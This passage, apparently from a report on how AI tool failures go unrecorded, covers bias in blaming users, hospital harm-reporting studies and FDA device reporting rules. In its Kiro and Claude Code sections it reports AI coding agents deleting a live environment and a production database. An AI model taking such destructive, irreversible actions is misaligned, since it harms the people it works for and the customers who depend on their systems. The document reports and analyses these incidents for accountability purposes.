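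The memorandum has stronger requirements for detecting failures than for reporting them. Agencies must monitor high-impact systems for harmful effects, correct any they find and give users a way to comment. OMB also lists the documents that agencies must publish or submit, including inventories, compliance plans and waivers. That list does not include reports of individual failures, so an agency could monitor its AI diligently and find many errors without reporting any of them.

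### How sincere people reach the wrong cause

Once someone notices a failure, the next step is to decide what caused it. Psychological experiments suggest that people with a stake in the answer often don't know that their tool failed, because the stake influences what they believe. The calculations about reporting and silence assumed that a team does know and is choosing whether to admit it.

Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman ran an experiment on the sale of a fictional company. Participants all read the same information about the company and estimated its value, but some played the buyer, some the seller, and others an auditor working for one side or the other. People on the seller's side publicly gave higher values. The difference remained when the experimenters asked for private estimates and offered money for coming close to the value that impartial experts had set. In a 2002 article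 in *Harvard Business Review*, Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Moore reported that the sellers' auditors privately valued the company about 30% higher, on average, than the buyers' auditors did. *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010) concludes that the participants believed their own biased assessments.

If an AI team's judgment works the same way, penalties for lying will not correct it, because when the team blames an ambiguous case on a careless physician, it sincerely believes that explanation. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem for cases with good records, because a log that shows exactly what a tool did leaves less room for interpretation than the value of a company does.

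Having chosen the tool oneself may add to the bias. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw had 240 business students act as a company's financial officer. Some of them decided which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research and development. For the others, a previous officer had already decided. The students then learned that the chosen division had done well or badly since, and they divided another $20 million between the two divisions. On average, they gave the previously chosen division these amounts:

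| | Division had done badly | Division had done well |
|---|---|---|
| Student made the first choice | $13.07 million | $9.18 million |
| Someone else made the first choice | $9.43 million | $8.35 million |

Students who had picked the struggling division gave it $3.64 million more than students who saw the same poor results but had not picked it. Giving a struggling division more money can be sensible, but that doesn't explain the difference between the two groups. Staw measured spending, not blame, so applying his finding to AI failures is a guess. A director who chose the scribe might respond to bad notes by paying for more physician training, which fits the belief that the physicians are the problem.

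Reports of bad news can also become more favorable as they move up an organization. Andrew Snow, Mark Keil and Linda Wallace surveyed software project managers about their status reports and in 2007 estimated that the managers biased 60% of them. Roughly 40% of all reports made the project look better than the manager thought it was, and 20% made it look worse. These figures rest on the managers' own accounts, and people may understate how often they bias their reports. The effect compounds when a report passes through several levels. If three managers in a row each softened 40% of the bad reports they received, only about 22 of every 100 would reach the top unsoftened (0.6³ = 0.216).

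H. Jeff Smith and Mark Keil proposed a theoretical model of this reluctance in 2003, drawing on research into whistleblowing and the "mum effect," people's general dislike of passing on bad news. In their model, an employee first judges whether someone ought to report the problem, then whether that duty is theirs, and finally whether to report it. An engineer who has concluded that a user made a mistake may stop at the first question because they see no failure in the tool to report.

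### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In December 2025 an AI coding tool called Kiro played a part in an outage at Amazon, and the company and some of its employees disagree about the cause. Kiro is agentic, meaning it can take actions for its user, such as changing a live system. Amazon launched it in July 2025, sells it to customers and uses it internally, so Amazon both develops the tool and rolls it out.

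Amazon pushed its own engineers to use Kiro, its AI coding tool. The Star's *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) reports that a November memo made Kiro the company's recommended AI coding tool. Peter DeSantis, a senior executive at Amazon Web Services (AWS), and Dave Treadwell, who heads the technology behind Amazon's online stores, signed the memo. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that leaders set a goal of 80% weekly use and tracked adoption closely. The Miami Herald describes the target as developers' weekly use of AI, without limiting it to Kiro.

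The employees' account of the outage comes from the *Financial Times*, which spoke to four people familiar with it. Engineers let Kiro change an AWS system, and the tool decided to "delete and recreate the environment." The interruption lasted 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, citing the same newspaper, adds that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers operating them, and that the engineers didn't need the second person's approval AWS would normally have required. One senior AWS employee knew of at least two such outages and called them "small but entirely foreseeable."

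In a rebuttal published in February 2026, Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and not to AI. It argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or with a manual change. According to Amazon, the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. It said it added them because it insists on learning from incidents, not because the event had a big impact. For more than two decades, it had reviewed incidents through a process called Correction of Error, whether or not they affected customers.

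Amazon also told the *Financial Times* that the involvement of AI tools was a "coincidence" and that the problem was "user error, not AI error." It said Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected." Amazon added that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

The rebuttal also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false." A spokesperson later told GeekWire that this event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The denial therefore concerned where in Amazon the outage happened, and left open whether an AI tool had contributed to it.

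A second dispute followed in March. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four severe incidents on Amazon's retail website in a single week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. Treadwell, who had co-signed the memo recommending Kiro, led the meeting that reviewed them. A document for the meeting originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. The *Financial Times* saw both versions, and *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) notes that CNBC also reported the deletion.

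Amazon published another rebuttal. It described the meeting as a routine weekly review and the outages as unrelated. Amazon said only one outage had involved AI tools, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It said that neither AI-written code nor AWS had played a part in any of the outages, and that it had fixed the problem and updated its internal guidance. It also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI, although Tom's Hardware had reported that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes. The company added that the *Financial Times* had corrected some of its initial assertions.

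None of this coverage identifies who deleted the reference or why. Treadwell had promoted a tool and then led a review of failures in which AI might have played a part, but that isn't evidence that he ordered the change. An editor may have removed the claim because the incidents didn't support it. Amazon's rebuttal covers outages over about a week, while the deleted phrase described a pattern over several months, so both could be accurate. Treadwell did acknowledge, in a note that Roytburg quotes from CNBC's reporting, that "best practices and safeguards" for generative AI were not yet fully established. But anyone who read only the final document would have had less reason to look for a pattern.

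### When "user error" is a fair finding

In its March statement, Amazon said the cause of the one incident involving an AI tool was "unrelated to AI." In its view, its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have. The engineer trusted bad advice, the AI tool produced it, the wiki behind it was out of date, and the company's systems failed to contain the mistake. These statements can all be true, but if an incident log has room for only one cause, the person filling it in chooses which to record.

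Blaming the user is sometimes right. Nolan describes how Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, when it erased a database with years of course data. A setup mistake on a new laptop had led the tool to treat the live site as safe to delete. Grigorev, who later recovered the data, wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and removed checks that should have prevented the deletion. He could decide which actions needed his approval, and he had no rollout of the tool to defend.

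The psychologist James Reason recommended a substitution test, which he credited to Neil Johnston: would another person with the same training probably have made the same mistake in the same situation? If so, blaming the individual misses the cause. The physician who signed the note without the penicillin allergy would probably pass this test, because most of her colleagues would also have missed the omission.

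The Kiro case is harder. Amazon is right that a person with those permissions could have deleted the same system, but Gizmodo objects that an AI agent, not a person, deleted it. If the employees' account is accurate, the outage required both the excessive permissions and the tool's drastic solution, and removing either would probably have prevented it. The Decoder argues that the later safeguards are hard to reconcile with a finding of user error. The safeguards are weak evidence against Amazon, since peer review is a sensible response to an access problem whether a person or an AI made the change. But they do suggest that the fault lay less with one engineer than with the company, which had let AI tools make changes without a second person's approval, so "organizational error" would have been a fairer name than "user error".

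Judging whether AI's involvement in an outage was a coincidence requires comparing outage rates for changes made with and without AI, which can't be done from a single case. Suppose engineers make 100 changes to live systems, 5 of the changes cause outages, and AI assisted with 3 of those 5. If AI assisted with 60 of the 100 changes, its outage rate was 5%, the same as for the other 40, and it's reasonable to call AI's involvement a coincidence. If it assisted with only 20, its rate was 15%, against 2.5% for the rest. Amazon's statements don't include these figures. As more engineers use AI, it will be involved in more outages by chance, so counts of AI-related outages will mean little without the number of AI-assisted changes.

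Amazon may already have part of the data it needs to measure how often AI-assisted code fails. It used to rank employees on an internal leaderboard by how much they used AI, and some admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated to rank higher. Amazon shut the leaderboard down in May 2026, and the Miami Herald reports that its replacement measures the AI-assisted code that ships. A company that can identify that code could also count how much of it later fails, as long as reviewers still record AI's involvement in incidents they attribute to users. VA can't make the same calculation for its chat tools because it doesn't know which notes they wrote.

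### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the blame can fall on the human nearest to it, even though that person had only limited control over what the system did. She calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the person's expense.

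One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the command to close the valve, not that the valve had closed. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, a mistake that the panel's design made much more likely.

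The physician who uses the scribe is likewise responsible for a note whose omissions she can hardly see. VA's AI leaders even assigned the blame before anything went wrong, when they stressed the user's responsibility for the chat tools.

Elish's idea fits the Kiro outage less well. An engineer who lets an agent work unsupervised on a live system has more control than a physician looking for a missing sentence, especially if the tool asks for permission by default. But Amazon wanted its engineers to use AI every week, and one told Nolan that people rely on it so heavily that they "stop reviewing the code altogether." An employer that encourages heavy use and can foresee careless review shares responsibility for the result.

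A finding of user error distorts the records most when it replaces a finding about the tool. VA's patient safety center now plans to check whether AI contributed when it investigates incidents. Under that approach, the missing penicillin allergy would count as both a physician's review error and an omission by the AI scribe.

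## What hospital staff report and what they leave out

A correct finding that an AI tool failed is lost if nobody records it. Little research measures how often hospitals record AI failures, but good studies measure how often they record harm in general. Two of the most useful come from the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), a different office from the one that inspected the Veterans Affairs chat tools.

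### Checking hospitals' logs against patients' records

A hospital's incident reporting system is passive surveillance, which relies on people to submit reports. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) used active surveillance, in which an independent party searches routine records for failures. It started with a random sample of 780 patients discharged in October 2008 who were on Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over. Nurses and medical coders screened the patients' records for signs of harm. Physicians then reviewed the 420 cases that either showed such signs or involved a return to the hospital within 30 days, and found 302 harm events.

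HHS OIG described each event to the hospital where it happened and asked whether an incident reporting system had captured it. Hospitals answered for 293 events, and their systems had captured 40. Staff had reported every patient fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 catheter-related events. They had reported 2 of the 18 events that ended in permanent disability or death.

HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (July 2025) repeated the study with patients discharged in October 2018.

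| | 2012 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the sample | 780 | 770 |
| Harm events the hospitals answered for | 293 | 266 |
| Where HHS OIG asked hospitals to look | Incident reporting systems | Incident reporting and other surveillance systems |
| Captured | 14% (40 events) | 35% (94 events) |
| Not captured | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | None | 16% |

The fall from 86% to 49% probably overstates the improvement. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, HHS OIG couldn't tell whether hospitals had captured the 16% of events in the last row. If hospitals missed all of those, the share not captured would be 65%. Hospitals missed 58% of the events that HHS OIG could classify.

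The second study also accepted more kinds of evidence. Fierce Healthcare reports that hospitals most often flagged the events they captured by reviewing medical records (54%) or monitoring patients in real time (40%). Neither method depends on a nurse or physician deciding to file a report, so staff may not have become much more willing to report. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*, an overview of the series, says only that hospitals "may have improved" and calls the results similar to those from more than a decade earlier.

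The data are also old. Hospitals answered the survey in 2023, five years after the patients went home, so some of the unclear cases may simply reflect staff turnover. The hospital stays also predate generative AI scribes.

### Harm that staff did not call harm

HHS OIG asked the hospitals why they had missed each event. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* gives the fullest list of their answers:

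| Hospital's explanation | Share of missed events |
|---|---|
| Staff did not consider the event to be harm | 46% |
| Staff could not distinguish it from the patient's underlying disease | 20% |
| Capturing such events was not standard practice | 16% |
| The hospital's systems should have captured it | 8% |
| The harm appeared after the patient went home | 4% |

Fierce Healthcare reports 18% for standard practice, but Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* also reports 16%. The remaining 6% or so fall outside these categories.

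Hospitals have a partial defense, because HHS OIG defined harm very broadly. Its definition covers undesirable outcomes of medical care "regardless of preventability, severity or cause" (quoted in BenefitsPRO, 2025). HHS OIG estimated that better care could have prevented only 43% of the events, so a hospital that recorded every preventable event and nothing else would have missed 57% by this measure. That hospital might reasonably say that its log was for errors, not side effects.

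Staff can't always tell which events were preventable until someone investigates. Clinicians also often don't acknowledge harm because it is so routine, according to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events Toolkit*, a guide to reviewing records. A catheter infection may seem like an ordinary complication to each nurse who sees one, even if the hospital has twice as many as it should.

Hospital staff may reason the same way about AI errors. If the vendor warns that the scribe makes mistakes and tells physicians to check every draft, a physician who notices a missing allergy may consider it a known limitation of the product, correct it, and see nothing unusual to report. Staff may also find it hard to tell whether the scribe's error caused a patient's harm, since a patient who reacts to amoxicillin might have had an allergy that nobody knew about.

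The 2012 study suggests that unclear definitions left more harm unreported than simple lapses did. Administrators thought staff had probably not considered 62% of all events reportable. Another 25% were of a kind that staff commonly reported but had not reported in that case, perhaps because they were busy or assumed a colleague would do it. HHS OIG calculated that if staff had reported those events too, the capture rate would have risen from 14% to 38%. Staff could therefore have followed the rules as they understood them and still left most of the harm unreported.

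Hospital managers contributed to this confusion. HHS OIG interviewed administrators at 34 hospitals, who said they wanted staff to report any harm, but none of these hospitals kept a list of the events that staff had to report. In the 2025 study, some hospitals tracked only events that caused serious injury or death. HHS OIG recommended that two federal health agencies help align definitions of harm across the country. Both agreed, but HHS OIG still lists the recommendation as unimplemented.

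A clearer list of what to report would help with AI only if it named AI failures. Reporting also depends on who sees the failures. Nurses filed 31 of the 40 reports in the 2012 study, so a tool used mainly by physicians, such as a scribe, may produce few reports regardless of what the list includes.

### What became of the recorded events

Recording an event did not usually lead to an investigation. HHS OIG had enough information about 48 of the 94 recorded events to tell what happened next. Hospitals had investigated 17 of those 48 and made improvements after 11. According to Fierce Healthcare, hospitals said they had not investigated others because they thought the harm was not preventable, had already dealt with the cause, or considered the event a known complication. Hospitals gave much the same reasons for not recording events.

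HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), a companion memo, checked the 94 captured events against the reporting rules of individual states and of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. Hospitals should have reported 15 of the events to their state, CMS, or both, but had reported 5.

Nine of the 15 were infections that CMS requires hospitals to report to a national tracking network, and hospitals had reported four. Eight, including two of the infections, fell under state reporting rules, and hospitals had reported one. The seven that hospitals did not report to states included two that caused permanent harm and two that contributed to patients' deaths.

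These numbers are too small to give a reliable national rate. If the 15 events were a simple random sample, they would be consistent with a true reporting rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. HHS OIG also counted "don't know" as not reported. In one of the fatal cases, a patient waited five days for surgery on dying intestinal tissue, and the hospital's staff could not confirm whether anyone had told the state.

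Hospitals also reported 7 of the 79 events that they weren't required to report. Altogether, outside bodies learned of 12 of the 266 events, or 4.5%. That figure excludes reports made to patient safety organizations under legal confidentiality.

In 2012, HHS OIG found that hospitals' own systems had never identified most of the events that should have been reported to states. It concluded that hospitals underreported mainly because they failed to identify events, not because they failed to pass on known ones. In the 2025 memo, however, hospitals knew about all 15 events and still failed to report up to 10 of them, so a better internal log would not have led to those reports.

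HHS OIG thinks that confusion about the rules probably contributed to the underreporting. One hospital did not report a case of *C. diff*, an intestinal infection, because staff believed the patient had arrived with it. HHS OIG's physicians determined that it developed more than three days after admission. The staff may have made an honest mistake, but it favored the hospital, because an infection that a patient brings in does not count against it. If confusion were the whole explanation, hospitals should sometimes also report infections by mistake when they don't need to. The 7 reports that the rules didn't require aren't evidence of such mistakes, because the memo describes them as voluntary reports made for learning.

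### The nursing units that recorded more errors

Staff who know that an event is reportable may still be afraid to report it. Psychological safety is a group's shared belief that its members can admit mistakes and raise concerns without punishment or humiliation. Much of the research on it goes back to a 1996 study by Amy Edmondson, published before she used the term. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Psych Safety's detailed summary of her paper of the same title, describes how she expected better-led hospital units to make fewer drug errors and found that they appeared to make more.

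Edmondson studied eight units at two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators counted drug errors by reading charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. They included errors that harmed patients and errors that could have. The rate ranged from 2.3 errors per 1,000 patient days in one unit to 23.7 in another. Meanwhile, 159 nurses, physicians and pharmacists answered a survey about their units.

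The units that rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly had more detected errors, and so did the units with better working relationships. Each measure's correlation with detected errors was 0.74, where 1 would mean that both rankings put the eight units in exactly the same order.

Edmondson's evidence suggests that the staff of well-led units were more willing to talk about their errors, rather than that good managers caused more of them. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors that investigators knew about only because someone had volunteered them, but 0.31 for errors that also turned up in the charts. With eight units, the lower correlation could easily be chance.

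Two further results support this. Harmful drug reactions that involved no human error were not related to leadership. One might have expected more of them in the well-led units if those units simply had sicker patients. And a researcher who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes, and that ranking closely matched the error rates, apart from one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial."

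The sample was only eight units, however, and the survey's direct measure of willingness to report had a weaker correlation (0.55) that was not statistically significant. Edmondson acknowledged that she could not separate errors made from errors detected. Her data therefore show that a low error count was no proof of safety, but not that open units were safer.

In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, Edmondson says openness is a feature of small work groups, not of whole hospitals, and depends heavily on particular physicians and nurse managers. A hospital that compares its departments may therefore find that its AI scribe seems to fail most often where the department head welcomes complaints.

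### Reading a rising count

The number of failures in a log is the product of two things:

recorded failures = actual failures × capture rate

Suppose reports about the scribe rise from 20 in one quarter to 40 in the next. Reporting may have improved, with staff reporting 20% of the scribe's 200 errors instead of 10%. Or the scribe may have gotten worse, perhaps after a bad software update, making 400 errors instead of 200 while staff still reported 10% of them. The log would show the same increase either way. Ten of the 34 administrators HHS OIG interviewed for the 2012 report said their data was sometimes hard to interpret, for example because more reports could mean either more events or better reporting.

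This ambiguity lets anyone defending a tool, such as an AI director, present a low count of reported errors as proof that the scribe works and a rising count as proof of a healthy reporting culture. Either claim may be true, but the hospital shouldn't accept it without a second measurement.

The best check doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report. Each quarter, the hospital could randomly select 200 visits for which patients have agreed to let it keep the recordings, and compare the scribe's drafts with those recordings. If reports double from one quarter to the next but 5% of the drafts contain a serious error in both, staff have probably become more willing to report. If the error rate rises from 5% to 10%, the scribe has probably got worse. With a sample of 200, the hospital can detect only large changes, since 5% is just 10 drafts.

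The mix of reports is a less reliable clue of openness. In both HHS OIG studies, hospitals were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm. Treating a rise in minor reports as proof of greater openness assumes that serious failures nearly always get recorded, and the filter model of workplace injuries makes a similar assumption.

Incident counts make bad targets. If a hospital rewards departments for having fewer AI incidents, the easiest way to earn the reward is to stop filing reports. The departments with the highest counts may be the ones that report most honestly.

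### Fear, futility and feedback

In 2008 HHS OIG wrote that hospital staff may not report events because they don't believe that reports lead to improvement, don't have time, or fear punishment. Recent survey results suggest that all three reasons remain common.

The latest published results of the federal survey on hospital safety culture, from 2024, cover 284,036 staff at 445 hospitals. According to AONL's *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*, 80% of respondents said that their supervisors consider staff suggestions on safety and act on concerns. Only 64% answered favorably about whether their hospital treats people fairly when they make mistakes and tries to learn from those mistakes, and 55% said there were enough staff to handle the workload.

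The difference between 80% and 64% matters for AI tools because reporting a tool's failure can mean admitting a mistake. A physician who reports that the scribe left out an allergy is also admitting that she signed the note without noticing. She may trust her manager to listen to her safety suggestion and still worry about the admission.

AHRQ, which runs the survey, warns on its *SOPS Hospital Database* page that participating hospitals volunteer their data and do not represent all US hospitals. Hospitals that take part may pay more attention to safety than those that don't. The agency scheduled a new round of data collection for June 2026.

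Futility, the belief that speaking up changes nothing, requires a different remedy from fear. Consultant Mark Graban's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (Lean Blog, 2026) draws on research by Ethan Burris of the University of Texas at Austin, who identified fear and futility as the two main reasons employees stay silent. Graban thinks HHS OIG's 2025 findings point mostly to futility, because staff did not sound afraid and few reports led to change. Of the 48 cases with enough information, 11 (23%) led to improvements.

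That is a reasonable reading of the second half of the study, but it is a weak argument against fear as a reason for not reporting. HHS OIG asked hospitals rather than questioning individual employees confidentially. An administrator filling in a form for a federal inspector may not know that a nurse kept quiet out of fear, and has little reason to write it down. The most common answer, that staff didn't consider the event to be harm, also doesn't indicate either fear or a belief that reporting is futile.

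Fear and a sense of futility can also reinforce each other. Someone who expects nothing to change has no reason to take even a small risk. If the vendor quietly fixes the allergy problem and nobody tells the physician who reported it, she may conclude that her report was useless, although it worked. A short reply to each person who files a report would take the hospital little effort and would address the sense of futility, but it wouldn't protect anyone from a vindictive manager.

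Health workers may not report problems even when they believe reporting matters. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* (Bhosale, Valipay and colleagues, 2026) combined 19 studies of how health workers report problems with medical devices. It found that 94% agreed that reporting makes patients safer, but only 17% had ever reported a problem, and 42% did not know that a national reporting program existed. Eighteen of the studies were from India, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. Some of the workers may also never have had a problem to report, so the 17% doesn't measure what share of problems get reported. Still, a campaign to persuade staff that reporting matters would achieve little if nearly all of them already agree and many don't know where to send a report.

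### Estimating the failures that everyone missed

A hospital can estimate how many failures it has missed by counting failures in two independent ways. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then catch a second batch and check what share is marked.

Suppose staff report 60 scribe failures, a random review of visits finds 50, and 15 failures appear on both lists. Staff had therefore reported 15 of the 50 failures that the review found, or 30%. If those 50 are typical, staff reported 30% of all failures, and the total is

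60 × 50 / 15 = 200

The two lists together contain 95 different failures (60 + 50 − 15), so an estimated 105 are on neither. The estimate can still hold if the reviewers miss many failures in the visits they check, as long as what they miss is unrelated to what staff report.

The estimate depends on a small overlap, so chance can change it a lot. With 10 failures on both lists instead of 15, the total would be 300, and with 20 it would be 150. A hospital should treat 200 as a rough guide.

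The independence assumption is harder to satisfy. It requires that the review be equally likely to find a failure whether or not staff reported it. In practice, staff and reviewers both find the more conspicuous failures, so the overlap is too large and the estimate too low.

For example, suppose the scribe really made 300 errors, of which 100 were obvious and 200 subtle:

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | All errors |
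|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Reported by staff | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Found by the review | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Expected on both lists | 20 | 0.5 | 20.5 |
| Estimate | 100 | 200 | 146 |

The totals are still 60 and 50, but if the hospital pools all the errors, it estimates 146, about half the true number. Separate estimates for obvious and subtle errors would be right on average, but the expected overlap for subtle errors is only half an error, so the actual overlap will usually be zero or one. If it is zero, the hospital can't calculate an estimate for subtle errors.

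Other problems push the estimate up. A review of signed notes won't find reported errors that physicians corrected before signing. The overlap shrinks, so the hospital overestimates the total. The same thing happens if reviewers skip visits that staff have already complained about, or if the hospital doesn't recognize that two differently worded entries describe the same failure. The reviewers should therefore work from the scribe's original drafts, choose visits at random and not see the staff reports until they have finished. They also need recordings of the visits, since omissions such as the missing allergy don't show in a note.

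HHS OIG's capture rate is the share of the harm found by inspectors that hospitals had also found. Applying it to all harm similarly assumes that hospitals were just as likely to find the harm that inspectors missed. But the inspectors searched medical records, and hospitals had found more than half of the events they captured the same way, so both would tend to miss harm that nobody wrote down. Hospitals therefore probably captured less than 35% of all harm.

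### A baseline for AI failures

Most of the harm in the HHS OIG studies came from ordinary care, such as surgery, drugs and catheters. Hospitals failed to record much of the harm from catheters, even though nobody was urging hospitals to adopt them. A hospital that records about a third of its AI scribe's failures is doing roughly as well as hospitals do with other harm, so there is no need to suspect its AI team of hiding failures.

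There is almost no direct evidence on AI to compare with this baseline. Veterans Affairs inspectors searched the department's safety reports for AI and found nothing, but that doesn't show what share of errors gets reported, because nobody had independently counted the chat tools' errors in patient care.

To find out whether promoters reduce reporting, a hospital would have to change who handles complaints while keeping everything else the same. For example, complaints about the AI scribe could go to the AI team for six months and then to the patient safety office for six months, with the same form and the same definition of failure. If reviewers found 50 failures in each period, and the hospital's log contained 5 of the first 50 and 15 of the second, the share of failures logged would have risen from 10% to 30%. The AI team's interest in the rollout could plausibly explain the difference,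 though staff might also have become better at spotting errors over the year. Switching different departments at different times would help to rule out that second explanation.

A promoter could also influence reporting the way nurse managers did in Edmondson's study. If the AI director treats complaints as resistance to change, physicians may become afraid to complain. Researchers who surveyed them would then attribute their silence to fear of blame, although that fear began with someone who had a stake in the tool.

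Definitions of an incident can hide the same influence, but they are at least written down. A hospital may count a near miss with an infusion pump as an incident but not one with the AI scribe. Unclear language wouldn't explain that difference. The hospital might have a good reason for it, but whoever wrote the narrower rule should have to give that reason, particularly if they also run the scribe's rollout.

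## What device manufacturers tell the regulator

When a medical device seriously injures a patient, a US hospital must tell the manufacturer but usually doesn't have to tell the government. The manufacturer then decides whether it must report the event to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so a company that sells the product controls the last step in reporting. But unlike a hospital's AI team, the manufacturer has a legal duty to report and a deadline.

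### Which events count

An adverse event report tells a regulator that a medical product may have caused harm or malfunctioned. eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, a page of the online federal code, sets out the basic duty. A manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report once it has information, from any source, that "reasonably suggests" its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would likely kill or seriously injure someone. FDA's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016) tells companies to presume that a malfunction will recur.

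The reporting threshold, the severity at which a law requires a report, is therefore low enough to include some near misses. If the FDA regulated the invented hospital's scribe as a medical device, the vendor would probably have to report the dropped penicillin allergy even though nobody took the drug. The scribe failed to perform as intended, and a pharmacist might not catch the same error for the next patient.

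The hospital would not. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out who must report what:

| Event | Hospital's duty | Manufacturer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Tell the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days | Tell the FDA within 30 days |
| Serious injury | Tell the manufacturer within 10 working days, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | Tell the FDA within 30 days |
| Malfunction that could kill or seriously injure someone if it recurred | None | Tell the FDA within 30 days |

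Manufacturers have 30 days to report a reportable event, starting when any employee, including a salesperson or an installer, learns of it. They have only five working days if the event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has asked in writing for faster reports.

The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) after removing trade secrets and patients' personal details. Manufacturers submit more than 95% of the reports, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

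The written reporting rules for manufacturers are stricter than most hospitals' own practice. Some hospitals dismissed events as known complications, but a manufacturer must report a death or serious injury even if the product's label warned about it. A company that fails to report can face fines, seizure of its products or criminal prosecution.

### The seller investigates its own product

The manufacturer must also investigate each event and evaluate its cause. This is practical because the company knows the design and can test a returned device, but it also means that the seller judges whether its own product was the cause.

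A manufacturer doesn't have to report a harm if a person qualified to make a medical judgment could reasonably conclude that the device did not cause or contribute to it. Physicians, nurses, risk managers and biomedical engineers qualify, and the FDA's guidance doesn't require them to be independent of the manufacturer. If a surgeon thinks the device worked and a colleague thinks it malfunctioned, the manufacturer weighs the two opinions and decides whether to report.

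A company must report a death or serious injury even if it blames the user. The FDA counts user error among the ways a device can contribute to harm, because such errors often reflect poor labeling or design. But if nobody died or was seriously injured, and the company decides that user error was the only cause, it can record the case in its own files without reporting it. In the allergy case, the vendor could decide that the near miss happened only because the physician failed to check the draft, and not report it to the FDA.

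Two rules partly offset this discretion. Filing a report is not necessarily an admission that the device was at fault, which should make reporting less risky for the company. The company must also keep a record of how it decided whether an event was reportable, and the FDA advises it to include the name and title of the person who decided. FDA inspectors can read and copy those files.

Manufacturers often haven't examined the device they report on. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* analyzed 5.1 million reports from 2015 to 2019 and found that the manufacturer had evaluated the device in 37% of them. Hospitals might not return a device, and the FDA can't require them to. The agency still expects the manufacturer to analyze the event in other ways, such as by reviewing similar complaints.

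### Reports that arrive late

Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, checked how well companies meet the 30-day deadline. For each report, they compared the date on which the manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date on which the FDA received the report. They covered 4,432,548 reports from September 2019 through December 2022, involving 3,028 manufacturers. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, the journal publisher's press release, gives the results:

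| Time from learning of the event to the FDA's receipt of the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Date missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

The press release opens with the claim that over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline. That figure includes reports without a usable date, some of which may have been on time. About 600,000 reports, or 16% of those with valid dates, were definitely late.

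About 7% of death reports were late, compared with 13% of injury reports and 14% of malfunction reports. One would expect death reports to be late most often if companies were mainly delaying their worst news. However, MedTech Dive notes that companies often file deaths as injuries or malfunctions, so the comparison may be unreliable. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those about the highest-risk class of devices were late, compared with 6.9% for the lowest-risk class.

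The study could measure only the delay that companies disclosed. A firm that entered a later notification date than the true one would look punctual, and a report that a firm never filed would not appear in the data.

Three manufacturers accounted for 54.8% of the late reports, according to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late*, and 13 devices accounted for 50.4%, according to Medical Device Network. The companies with the most late reports included Becton Dickinson (BD), Medtronic and Abbott, and the devices included infusion pumps, insulin pumps and glucose monitors. These are large companies with widely used products, so they would have many late reports even if they were no slower than other companies. A fair comparison would require each company's late reports as a share of all its reports.

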